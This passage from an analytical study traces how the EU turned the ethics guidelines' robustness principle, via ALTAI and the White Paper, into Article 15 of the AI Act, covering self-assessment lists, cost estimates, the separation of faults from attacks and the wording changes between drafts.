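In the 2018 draft, the most useful question is whether the data is representative enough of the case. The supplier could truthfully answer yes before the sale, but would have to answer no after the hospital changed scanners. The group wanted organisations to repeat the assessment continuously, but none of the robustness questions would prompt anyone to do so when the new scanner arrived. The question about a strategy to monitor and test the product could also expose the problem, if the monitoring counts missed cases.

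The 2019 list includes the question about unexpected situations and environments. A supplier who took it seriously would have tested the classifier on images from several scanners before selling it and seen the drop before it affected a patient. The group also asked whether developers had a process for describing the settings in which the system fails. An honest answer might have led to a warning in the manual that the software was tested on only one type of scanner. Another question is whether the supplier can tell when the system makes an unacceptable number of errors. This question would not help if the supplier had defined "unacceptable" as an accuracy below 95%.

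ALTAI no longer has the question about unexpected environments, but several others apply. The most obvious is whether there is a mechanism for deciding when changes to the AI system merit a new review of its robustness and safety. Whether this question covers the hospital's case depends on what counts as the system, because the hospital replaced the scanner but not the software. ALTAI's glossary separates a system from its environment and treats sensors as the link between them, so the scanner is arguably a sensor and therefore part of the system. But the supplier could just as easily conclude that the system had not changed, and the hospital might not even tell the supplier about the new scanner.

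The group also asked whether the training data represents the environment in which the system will operate, and whether someone monitors the system's accuracy. In a footnote to the second question, it warned that accuracy may not be the best measure and suggested counting false positives and false negatives. Counting these errors would help here, because false negatives rise from 3 to 15 while accuracy barely changes. But to count them, the hospital needs to know the correct diagnoses, which may take weeks to collect.

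Two faster checks are in the part on transparency, where someone concerned with robustness might not look. The first is whether the organisation continuously assesses the quality of the input data, with missing values, wrong formats and badly calibrated sensors as the group's examples of problems. The new images would pass this check because they are complete, correctly formatted and, to a doctor, better than the old ones. The second concerns the quality of the outputs, where the group suggested looking for anomalies. This would work better because the number of flagged images falls from 77 to 60 per 1,000, which the hospital can see without knowing any diagnoses.

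The question about low confidence scores helps only if the classifier's scores drop on the new images. Models' confidence scores often stay high on unfamiliar data, so the hospital should not rely on a drop.

Any of the three lists could therefore reveal the problem. The pilot list gives the best chance of finding it before the sale, and ALTAI the best chance afterwards, so a supplier would benefit from using both.

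### Limits of self-assessment

Such a list is mainly useful as a reminder. If nobody at a small firm has heard of data poisoning, a question about it may lead someone to look it up. A list can also show who is responsible for a task and leave a record of what the firm considered. For this reason the group advised organisations to complete ALTAI with a mixed team, including developers, lawyers, purchasing staff and the people who will work with the system.

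A yes answer does not show how well a supplier did the work. One supplier might test its classifier on 200 images from a single hospital and another on 20,000 images from thirty hospitals, and both can say that they have verification and validation methods in place.

The lists also contain no thresholds. The group never specified how accurate a system should be, how many attacks it should withstand or how much its performance may fall in new conditions. This is understandable, since no single figure would suit every system. But in the draft, the group had announced that the next version would include "specific metrics" and separate lists for four uses of AI, including medical diagnosis and treatment. Neither the 2019 guidelines nor ALTAI contains these lists. In a policy brief on the guidelines for the think tank cep, Gasparotti and Hoffmann found the list helpful but wanted concrete examples.

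The group wrote in the draft that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes", and in the pilot list that completing the questions was no evidence of legal compliance. ALTAI, the final version, has a disclaimer in which the members decline to guarantee even that a system assessed with it meets the group's own seven requirements. The European Commission nevertheless called ALTAI an "accessible and dynamic checklist" in its announcement, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

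### Criticism of ALTAI

The yes-or-no format has attracted the most criticism. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI products against ethical requirements, objects that most of the questions are simple yes-or-no checks that lack the detail AI models need. It also cites an earlier review's finding that ALTAI lacks recommendations that industry could act on. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, on AI tools for hospitals, similarly argues that answering the robustness questions properly requires deep knowledge of cybersecurity and safety standards, and that designers should explain why they chose one safeguard over another.

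Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system still in development. They found the list largely applicable, although they could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency. They recommended versions for different stages of a system's life, adaptations for particular industries and less repetition. The last request is fair, even though the expert group had revised the list partly to remove overlaps. In the robustness part alone, the group asked three times, in slightly different words, whether the system could have "adversarial, critical or damaging" effects.

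The web version produces a score for each requirement and sometimes gives recommendations, so it only partly answers the complaint about missing advice. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports that a factory system did very well on robustness and worse on two other requirements, for which the tool generated no recommendations. The scores are also based on the developers' own answers, so a high score may only mean that they rated themselves generously.

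Other users, including partners in SHAPES, a project that tested AI-based technologies in several pilots, found the tool reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. On the day ALTAI came out, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, praised it in *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020) as practical support for organisations large and small. Her opinion was not independent, since she was a member of the expert group.

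The expert group has since disbanded, but ALTAI already contains part of a reply to its critics. The group described the list there as an "initial approach" that organisations should adapt to their sector by adding or leaving out questions. This answers the complaint that the list is too general better than the complaint about its format, because a company that may choose its own questions and grade its own answers can easily avoid the awkward ones.

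*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), the final report of the CEPS task force, went on to question the aim itself, recommending that standards and certification support the reliability of AI rather than its trustworthiness. Its proposals are closer to engineering than to self-assessment. For example, a company could keep a clone of the system as a control and compare how the two behave. The hospital's supplier could run such a clone on images from the old scanner, and the difference in the share of flagged images would soon reveal a problem.

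A simpler remedy is to keep the questions and ask for evidence. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* does this for medical AI, in a table that matches ALTAI's requirements with the evidence a developer should be able to show. For robustness, the table lists reliability under distribution shift, a term ALTAI does not use, and the evidence includes stress tests, penetration test reports and fallback procedures for the clinic. If the supplier in the example had been asked for a stress test, he would have had to produce results from more than one scanner or admit that he had none.

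## How the Commission turned the principle into a legal duty

The European Commission moved from voluntary guidance to binding law in two steps. In February 2020 it set out options for a law in the White Paper, and in April 2021 it proposed the law, with the robustness requirement in Article 15.

### Robustness in the White Paper

"Robustness and accuracy" is one of six types of requirement for high-risk systems in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The other five concern training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight and remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Under the robustness heading, the Commission listed four elements that a law could contain:

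- Systems are robust and accurate, "or at least correctly reflect their level of accuracy", in all phases of their life cycle.
- Their outcomes are reproducible.
- They can deal adequately with errors or inconsistencies in all phases of their life cycle.
- They are resilient against open attacks and against subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms, and measures are in place to limit the damage.

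The Commission took much of this wording from its own summary of the guidelines. On 8 April 2019, the day the guidelines came out, it published a communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, with a short paragraph on each of the seven requirements. The paragraph on robustness already contained the option on accuracy, the reproducible outcomes, the errors and inconsistencies, and the two kinds of attack. The expert group had used the phrase "errors or inconsistencies" in its 2018 draft but removed it from the final guidelines, so that part of Article 15 seems to go back to a sentence in the draft.

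The communication also called for a fallback plan, which is missing from the White Paper's four elements. The closest equivalent is under human oversight, where the Commission suggested that a driverless car should stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

The option on accuracy would have allowed a weak system onto the market if its provider disclosed the weakness. Suppose a program predicts faults in power lines, and only 70% of its warnings are correct. A network operator who knows this can treat each warning as a hint and send an inspector. For some tasks nobody can build anything better, and a system with a disclosed weakness is safer than one whose accuracy is overstated. But disclosure protects the person who reads the figure, and the error often harms someone else. A job applicant gains little if the employer knows that the software rejects 30% of good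 candidates.

The Commission also promised to specify the requirements further, so that they would provide "a clear benchmark" for those who had to comply.

### The consultation

The Commission invited comments on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020. According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, it received 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society organisations. One question asked how important six possible requirements were. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff paper published with the proposal, contains the results:

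| Requirement | Very important | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear liability and safety rules | 72% | 19% | 1% |
| Human oversight | 63% | 22% | 3% |
| Robustness and accuracy | 62% | 27% | 2% |
| Quality of training data | 62% | 22% | 3% |
| Information on purpose and nature of the system | 61% | 28% | 2% |
| Keeping of records and data | 55% | 28% | 3% |

Respondents rated robustness highly, but they rated the other requirements highly too. Few people would call accuracy unimportant, and the question did not ask how robust a system should be or who should check it. Respondents disagreed more about whether to limit the new requirements to high-risk systems, which 42.5% supported and 30.6% had doubts about.

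The Commission also received more than 450 position papers, in which respondents could explain their views more fully. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) commented on each of the four elements. Belfield had also co-written the Cambridge submission on the draft guidelines.

They wanted the Commission to judge robustness by whether a system actually copes with errors and attacks. Otherwise, a company could call its product robust because it was carefully designed, even if it failed in use. They therefore recommended extensive testing before launch and periodically afterwards.

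They also thought looking for anomalies was not enough in high-risk areas, where mistakes are hard to reverse. A system should stop if its inputs or outputs fall outside a range its developers have defined as safe. An insulin pump, for example, could refuse to deliver a dose ten times the patient's usual one. This rule would have given the guidelines' fallback plans the trigger they lacked, but it would not catch a wrong dose that looks normal.

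Belfield and colleagues also warned that systems that are safe alone can be dangerous together, as when trading programs react to one another and cause a sudden market crash. They therefore advised against testing closely linked systems in isolation.

Their remaining requests concerned the promised benchmarks. They argued that because most AI systems are not deterministic, the Commission should specify which outcomes have to be reproducible and by what statistical measure. They asked it to do the same for measures against attacks, such as red-teaming, bug bounties and hardware security features.

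### The problem and the options

The impact assessment for the AI Act explains why the Commission thinks a law is necessary and compares the alternatives. It lists six problems, and robustness belongs mainly to the first, the risk to people's safety and security.

The European Commission described several ways AI causes such risks. Models may generalise poorly from their training data, so a self-driving car could malfunction in an unexpected road situation. A robot whose goal is to work as fast as possible could injure someone in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. Attackers could poison the training data, alter inputs, build a copy of the model or use a backdoor, a hidden way around the normal security measures. The Commission described model copying correctly, whereas ALTAI had confused it with model inversion.

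Existing safety law did not deal with these risks well. It often did not cover software sold on its own, and it had no specific requirements to keep AI reliable over its lifecycle. Its checks before sale also relied on a product staying much the same afterwards, but a system that continues to learn can change after it is sold.

The Commission compared five options:

| Option | Who would have to meet the requirements |
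|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Providers who choose to apply for it |
| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | Depends on each law |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Providers of high-risk systems |
| 3+. The same, with codes of conduct | As in option 3, and other providers if they wish |
| 4. One law for all AI | Providers of every AI system |

The Commission chose option 3+. Every option except option 2 contains the same requirement on accuracy, robustness and security. They differ in who must comply and how authorities check compliance. None of the five options includes a different kind of robustness requirement, such as a minimum test score.

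By then, the Commission had also changed its plan for the clear benchmark. The law would contain only high-level requirements, and harmonised standards would supply the technical detail because they are easier to update.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It approved a substantially revised version on 21 March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

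### The cost of robustness

The cost figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside experts wrote. They used the Standard Cost Model, a common way of estimating what a law costs companies. For each requirement, the analyst lists the necessary activities, estimates how long each one takes and multiplies the time by a wage:

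cost of a requirement = sum over all activities of (hours needed × hourly wage)

The hours were based on a reference table from the Normenkontrollrat, the German body that checks the cost of new laws. The wage was the Eurostat figure for the information and communication sector. The model assumes an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and a company that has not yet done any of the required work, so the results are theoretical maximums.

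| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Part of the headline figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, since users bear it |
| Total | €29,277 | |

Robustness and accuracy is the most expensive item, at 37% of the total cost. That total is about 17% of the development cost, which agrees with a summary of the study published by the legal information service DataGuidance.

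But the main cost estimate in the proposal is only €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The European Commission added up the costs of data, documentation and information, which come to €10,780, and took about two thirds of that, because companies would do some of this work without a law. It left out robustness, reasoning that companies have to make sure their products work anyway. Only companies that do not follow normal business practice would have to pay the €10,733 for robustness.

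This argument is reasonable for accuracy, since no hospital will keep buying software that misses most fractures. It is much weaker for resistance to attacks. A CV-sorting program can satisfy employers for years even if applicants can raise their scores by adding keywords in white text that only the software reads. An employer who never notices the trick will not pay for protection against it.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for the law, because there would be little need for Article 15 if nearly all providers already made their systems robust. The companies whose behaviour Article 15 is supposed to change would bear the cost. For a supplier that had done none of the work, adding robustness would roughly double the maximum cost from €10,780 to €21,513, which is nearly 13% of the development cost.

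For the whole EU, the Commission estimated compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It assumed companies would invest up to €65 billion in AI and that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk. On the same assumptions, the robustness requirement would add roughly €200 million to €600 million if no provider had yet done anything to meet it. The true figure is surely lower but unlikely to be zero.

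Critics thought the official estimate was too low. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected to the treatment of quality management systems, the documented procedures by which a company controls its own work. He calculated that the cost would reduce the profits of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, or about €400,000, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. This cost covers more than robustness, and a company with several products could spread it among them. But a company would need such procedures to plan and record its robustness tests, so the price of the tests alone leaves out part of the cost of robustness.

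Axel Voss also drew a comparison with the EU's data protection law, for which the Commission had calculated the savings from common rules but not the cost of compliance.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021) expected high costs and a lot of paperwork, and it warned that some requirements would be difficult to implement without harmonised standards. Without those standards, the robustness estimate of €10,733 in particular is much less exact than it looks, because the hours a company needs depend on which tests it has to pass, and in 2021 nobody knew which tests those would be.

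### Article 15 in the 2021 proposal

Article 15 of the 2021 proposal already had its present title, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", and most of its present structure. It had four paragraphs, because the one on benchmarks was added later.

Paragraph 1 required high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "in the light of their intended purpose" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 required providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 3 covered errors, faults and inconsistencies, gave backup plans as one possible solution, and contained the first rule on feedback loops. Paragraph 4 covered attacks.

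Paragraph 3 required systems to "be resilient", which was stricter than the final Act's requirement that they be "as resilient as possible". Read literally, the earlier wording was impossible to satisfy, since no system withstands every error.

Three recitals explained the article. Recital 49 tied the appropriate level to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a level of accuracy that is acceptable one year may be too low five years later. Recital 50 called technical robustness a key requirement and listed "unexpected situations" among the things a system should withstand. The guidelines and the pilot list had also mentioned such situations, but the article does not. Recital 51 covered cybersecurity.

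In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines", already state of the art for many careful companies, and "piloted by more than 350 organisations". The last claim is somewhat overstated, because those organisations had only tried out a pilot list of questions. Answering them is quite different from meeting a duty that an authority can enforce.

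### What the Commission kept and dropped

The table compares the guidelines and the pilot list with the whole proposal, because some parts of the requirement ended up outside Article 15.

| Part of the expert group's requirement | Fate | Place in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack | Kept | Article 15(4) |
| Model leakage | Dropped | Not in the list of AI-specific attacks |
| Unintended uses and abuse | Moved and narrowed | Article 9, on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" |
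| Dual use (pilot list only) | Dropped | None |
| Red teams and bug bounties | Dropped | None; Article 9 requires testing in general |
| Technical fallback plans | Kept as a suggestion | Article 15(3) |
| Handing over to a human operator | Moved | Article 14, on human oversight |
| More safety measures for greater risks | Moved | Risk categories and Article 9 |
| Accuracy | Kept | Article 15(1) and (2) |
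| Indicating how likely errors are | Narrowed | A general accuracy level in the instructions |
| Reliability in a range of situations | Narrowed | Article 15(1) and (3); recital 50 |
| Reproducibility | Dropped | None |
| Replication files | Moved and narrowed | Technical documentation, Annex IV |

The European Commission included reproducibility in the White Paper but later dropped it. In the impact assessment, it gave three general reasons for leaving out some of the expert group's principles: they were too vague, too difficult to put into practice, or already covered by other laws. Its examples were privacy and environmental and social well-being, so it is not certain that any of these reasons applied to reproducibility. Vagueness is the most likely one. The guidelines had asked for experiments that others can repeat, while the White Paper asked for reproducible "outcomes", which Belfield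 and colleagues had pointed out could mean many things.

The Act partly serves the purpose of reproducibility by requiring providers to describe in the technical documentation how they trained and tested the system. An inspector can use this to retrace what the provider did, but the provider does not have to show that repeating the work would give the same result.

The expert group wanted an AI system to be able to indicate how likely errors are, and the Commission weakened this in two steps. Under the White Paper, the system had to reflect its level of accuracy correctly, which could still mean giving a figure for each answer. The proposal only required the provider to declare a general level of accuracy in the instructions.

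Article 15 was also stricter in one respect than the White Paper's option, which would have accepted a system that was either accurate or correctly stated its accuracy. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and the provider to declare that level, so the program for power lines, with its low but correctly stated accuracy, might no longer qualify.

Dual use had little chance of becoming law. The expert group had already removed it from ALTAI, and a footnote in the European Commission's White Paper excluded the misuse of AI for criminal purposes from the paper's scope. The impact assessment uses "dual use" as export law does, for goods with both civilian and military uses. The proposal covered such goods and exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes. But it did not require providers to answer the pilot list's question of whether other people could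 use a harmless program to do harm.

Article 9 required providers to consider foreseeable misuse, which the proposal defined as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The definition better fits a tired nurse who uses an adult dosing program for a child than a criminal who uses a drug-design program to make poison.

EU product law usually leaves methods to standards, and the omission of red-teaming fits that practice. However, the Commission did not follow it consistently, since Article 15 mentions backup plans, which are also a method. The testing required by Article 9 did not fully replace red-teaming, because it used metrics and thresholds that the provider had defined beforehand, whereas a red team looks for failures that nobody has thought to define.

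The most important addition is the "appropriate level". In its pilot list, the expert group had asked developers what level of accuracy their system needed but had not obliged them to reach it. The Commission made reaching an appropriate level a requirement and tied that level to the system's intended purpose. Because providers define that purpose, they have some influence over the standard they must meet. For example, a company whose software performs badly on children's X-rays can limit it to adults and still meet the requirement. This may be the right result, provided that hospitals read the instructions and don't use the software on children.

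The requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle developed from the White Paper's phrase "all life cycle phases". The duty to declare accuracy comes from the same document, where the Commission suggested, under the heading on information, telling users the expected level of accuracy. The duty to name the metrics was new. It makes the declared figure much more useful, because overall accuracy alone can hide a sharp rise in missed cases, as in the example of the hospital's new scanner.

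### From an aim for everyone to a duty on providers

The expert group had addressed its guidelines to everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever the system does, but Article 15 applied only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a communication published with the proposal, justifies the narrower scope on the grounds that the law should intervene only where strictly necessary and keep the burden on companies low. The Commission estimated that the proposal would place no legal robustness requirement on at least 85% of AI applications, though their providers could still follow a voluntary code of conduct.

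The definition of high-risk had also changed since the White Paper, which normally required both a risky sector and a risky use. The European Commission dropped the sector test in its impact assessment because a use can be harmless in a risky sector, such as document management in a court, or dangerous in a generally safe one. The proposal instead covered regulated products and listed uses, essentially the same two categories as in the Act.

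Before selling one of the remaining systems, a provider now had to show that the system met the requirement. Afterwards, authorities could demand the documentation and order corrections. A breach of Article 15 could bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

For most uses listed in Annex III, however, providers would carry out the check before sale themselves. Belfield and colleagues had argued strongly against this and wanted independent testing centres, since companies should not be "marking their own homework". The Commission replied, in effect, in the memorandum to the 2021 proposal that too few people yet knew how to audit AI. Self-assessment was therefore carried over from the ethics guidelines into law, though a false answer could now lead to a fine.

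The White Paper had suggested giving each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, whether developer or user. The proposal made the provider alone responsible for Article 15. Users had to follow the instructions, monitor the system, report risks, and make sure that any input data they controlled was relevant to the system's purpose.

This division works well for faults that exist when the system is sold, but less well for later ones. In the scanner example, the supplier would still be responsible for consistent performance, but the hospital, which knows about the change, would have no duty under Article 15 to test whether the software still worked.

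## How faults were separated from attacks

The expert group put faults and attacks under one requirement, but the AI Act covers faults in Article 15(4) and attacks in Article 15(5). The Commission separated them while drafting the law, after the White Paper of February 2020.

### How "faults" entered the text

The phrase "errors or inconsistencies" passed from the 2018 draft to the law through *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission's communication summarising the guidelines. The Commission kept nearly all of the draft's opening sentence on robustness. Its main change was to shorten the list of five phases, from design to use, to "all life cycle phases".

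Oddly, the Commission summarised the final guidelines with a sentence the group had deleted. Perhaps officials based their summary on the December draft and never updated this part. But the contrast between "overt attacks" and "more subtle attempts" at manipulation appears in neither version of the guidelines, so they did not simply copy the draft.

The European Commission reused the phrase in the White Paper, still without "faults". The earliest known text with all three words is a draft of the law that circulated on social media before the official proposal. A French legal blog post, hervecausse.info's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), reproduces it. The leaked draft is undated but cites resolutions that Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020, so it must be later. The Commission's drafters therefore added "faults", and the Council and Parliament kept the word.

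| Date | Text | Wording | Attacks under the same heading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Draft guidelines | "errors or inconsistencies" | Yes |
| April 2019 | Final guidelines, robustness section | Phrase absent | Yes |
| April 2019 | Commission's communication | "errors or inconsistencies" | Yes |
| February 2020 | White Paper | "errors or inconsistencies" | Yes |
| July 2020 | ALTAI | "design or technical faults" | Yes |
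| After October 2020 | Leaked draft of the law | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | No, separate paragraph on security |
| April 2021 | Official proposal | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | No, separate paragraph on cybersecurity |
| June 2024 | AI Act | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" | No, separate paragraph on cybersecurity |

The drafters also specified that errors may arise within the system or its environment, particularly through interaction with people or other systems. This wording probably comes from the guidelines, which mention changing environments and other agents that interact with the system in an adversarial way. The Commission left out "adversarial", so the clause covered ordinary users and other machines. It dealt with attackers in a separate paragraph.

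ALTAI is one possible source of the word "faults". It came out in the right period, and in it the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked developers about design faults, technical faults and fault tolerance. But EU machinery law is at least as likely a source. Since 2006 it has required manufacturers to design control systems so that neither a fault in the hardware or software nor an error in the logic leads to a hazardous situation. Officials writing a product safety law would have known that rule well.

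### What engineers mean by a fault

"Fault" has a precise meaning in dependable computing, the study of how to build computer systems that people can rely on even when parts of them go wrong. The standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004), defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The expert group used almost the same words in ALTAI. It also explained resilience as "robustness when facing changes", which is close to Laprie's later definition. At least one member or adviser evidently knew this literature.

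Avizienis and his colleagues describe a chain of three events. A fault is a cause, such as a broken wire or a programmer's mistake. It may do nothing for years, but when it becomes active it produces an error, which they define as an incorrect state inside the system. If the error reaches the output and the system no longer does what it should, the result is a failure. Fault tolerance means breaking the chain before a failure occurs, for example by detecting the error and switching to a spare part.

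The hospital with the new scanner fits this chain reasonably well. The fault is that the supplier trained the classifier on images from only one type of scanner. It has no effect until the hospital buys another type. Then the software computes too low a probability of a collapsed lung, which is the error, and reports the image to the doctor as normal, which is the failure. If the doctor relies on that report and sends the patient home, the software's failure becomes a fault in the hospital's care.

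The example also shows that this vocabulary is hard to apply to machine learning. An engineer can find and replace a broken wire, but no single number in the trained model is wrong, and the training images were good for the old scanner. Whether the narrow training set counts as a fault depends on what the supplier should have expected. "Faults" therefore describes dead sensors and programming mistakes better than distribution shift. "Inconsistencies" in the environment may fit the scanner example better.

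Article 15 does not follow the engineers' chain. It lists errors before the faults that cause them, leaves out failures, and includes "inconsistencies", which is not in the taxonomy. The drafters seem to have added an engineering word to a phrase they already had, without adopting the theory behind it.

The theory also cannot explain why faults were separated from attacks. Avizienis and his colleagues classify faults partly by whether someone caused them with malicious intent, so they treat an attack as a kind of fault. The expert group took a similar view in ALTAI, where a single question under the heading on resilience to attack lists technical faults, outages, attacks and misuse together.

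### From fallback plans to technical redundancy

In ALTAI, the group split the guidelines' fallback plan between two questions. The first is whether developers planned fault tolerance through a duplicated or parallel system. The second is whether they have tested "failsafe fallback plans" for errors "of whatever origin".

The Commission's drafters combined the two ideas. In the leaked draft, they wrote that providers "shall" use technical redundancy to make their systems robust, and they gave backup and fail-safe plans as examples. By April 2021 they had changed "shall" to "may", making redundancy a suggested method rather than a required one.

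This was a sensible change, because redundancy works well only if the parts fail independently. Suppose three sensors measure the pressure in a boiler, each gives a wrong reading with probability *p*, and the controller follows the majority. The vote can go wrong only if at least two sensors are wrong at the same time, which has the probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If *p* is 1%, the result is about 0.03%, so three sensors are over thirty times as reliable as one. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a voltage surge, the probability quadruples to about 0.12%. Three identical copies of a trained model given the same image all make the same mistakes, so the probability is 1%, the same as for one copy.

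The expert group had partly allowed for this in ALTAI by noting that the parallel system could be "AI-based or 'conventional'". A conventional program has its own weaknesses, but it is less likely to share those of the AI system. Article 15 does not mention this option, although "technical redundancy" is broad enough to include it.

The Commission also describes a fail-safe plan as a form of redundancy, which it usually isn't. For example, a train whose brakes engage when the air pressure drops has no spare brakes and simply stops. Recital 75 of the AI Act better describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

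This recital supplies the trigger that the guidelines lacked, and it resembles the safe range that Belfield and colleagues had recommended in their response to the White Paper. But recitals are not legally binding, and stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a driverless car follows its fail-safe plan and halts in the fast lane of a motorway.

The leaked draft contained another possible trigger, a requirement that high-risk systems tell users when they did not meet their declared level of accuracy, so that the users could take action. This would have been stronger than Article 15's current requirement to declare accuracy in the instructions. It would also have been hard to implement, because a system can't measure its accuracy without correct answers to compare its outputs with. The Commission removed the requirement before it published the proposal.

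### A separate duty on attacks

Nolte and colleagues call the 2021 proposal the first official document to distinguish robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission had already separated the three in the leaked draft, although it still called cybersecurity "security". It gave each its own paragraph and required a "high level" of each, but only the level of accuracy also had to be "appropriate" for the system's purpose. In the official proposal, the Commission dropped "high" and required an "appropriate" level of all three.

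The Commission did not explain why it took attacks out of robustness, but one likely reason is certification. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for certifying the security of digital products, and under Article 42 of the 2021 proposal, such a certificate could show that a system met the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This arrangement is much easier to operate if the law specifies which requirements those are. Certification would also explain the change from "security" to "cybersecurity".

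The official proposal also changed who counts as an attacker, replacing the leaked draft's "malicious third parties" with "unauthorised" ones. An authority therefore does not have to prove malice. For example, an exam-scoring program should withstand a curious student's attempt to trick it, even if the student means no harm.

The separation was still incomplete in 2021, when Recital 50 of the proposal named malicious actions among the risks that technical robustness should protect against. The member states' governments removed malicious actions from that recital in the Council text, and Recital 75 of the final Act follows their version. The Council changed almost nothing in the two paragraphs themselves.

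Meanwhile, the list of attacks grew:

| Text | Attacks and weaknesses named | Status of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, 2018 | Hacking; malicious data (under data governance) | Voluntary |
| Final guidelines, 2019 | Data poisoning, model leakage, attacks on infrastructure | Voluntary |
| White Paper, 2020 | None by name | Option for a law |
| ALTAI, 2020 | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion | Voluntary |
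| Leaked draft | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Measures "may include" these |
| 2021 proposal and Council text | The same three | Required "where appropriate" |
| Parliament text and AI Act | Adds model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks | Required "where appropriate" |

Parliament's most useful addition is "confidentiality attacks", which restores model leakage after the Commission had left it out. The new term covers both the theft of a model and the extraction of its training data, so providers have to consider both even if they confuse the names, as the expert group did in ALTAI. "Model evasion" adds less, since adversarial examples were already on the list.

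The leaked draft also helps explain why "model flaws" appears in a list of attacks. In that draft, the list covered things providers might "prevent and control for", which can include flaws as well as attacks. In the official proposal, the drafters inserted "attacks" before data poisoning and added short explanations of the other terms, but they kept "model flaws" at the end. A flaw is a fault, so the paragraph on attacks still includes one kind of fault.

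### "As resilient as possible"

The 2021 proposal and the Council text both required systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Parliament changed this to "as resilient as possible" in its amendments of June 2023, published in the Official Journal the following January (European Parliament, 2024).

| Subject | 2021 proposal and Council text | Parliament text | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
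| Errors and faults | Systems must be resilient | Technical and organisational measures must make systems "as resilient as possible" | "As resilient as possible"; the measures are in a separate sentence |
| Redundancy | A possible method | A possible method, with input from the user where necessary | A possible method |
| What attackers may try to alter | Use or performance | Use, behaviour, outputs or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
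| Measures against AI-specific attacks | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control | As in the Parliament text |
| Security by design and by default | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

Parliament's longer list of measures against attacks is more realistic than the proposal's. A provider who has to respond to attacks and resolve them must plan for the possibility that some will succeed, as security teams normally do. The words about input from the user, which the negotiators left out of the final law, would have helped too. In the scanner example, the hospital is the first to know about the new machine, and the supplier can hardly plan a backup for a change it hasn't been told about.

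The new phrase raises a question of interpretation, because paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness. Suppose the supplier of the X-ray software could test it on ten more types of scanner for €50,000 and expects to find very few extra mistakes. The supplier could argue that the software's present level of robustness is appropriate, but would struggle to argue that a higher level is impossible.

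Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its more specific form. For robustness, "appropriate" then means "as resilient as possible". They soften this reading with Article 8, which refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9, which allows an acceptable remaining risk and requires a balance between the different requirements. In practice, the supplier would have to do what is possible with current methods, up to the point where other requirements suffer or the remaining risk is acceptable, which is probably close to what most people would call appropriate.

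They also conclude that the law is stricter about faults than about attacks, since it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over errors in their own systems than over what outsiders do.

The history of the text makes this conclusion doubtful. In 2021 both paragraphs required systems to be resilient. Parliament then changed the one on faults to "as resilient as possible", which is a weaker duty if taken literally, so the change looks more like a concession than a tightening. Parliament may have seen no need for a similar concession in the paragraph on attacks, which already said that technical solutions should be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

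However, a court would give more weight to the final wording than to this history, and the wording does not mention cost. EU medical device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but it limits this to reductions that do not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Article 15 states no such limit, so the supplier cannot be sure that the €50,000 test is optional.

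### The split in machine-learning terms

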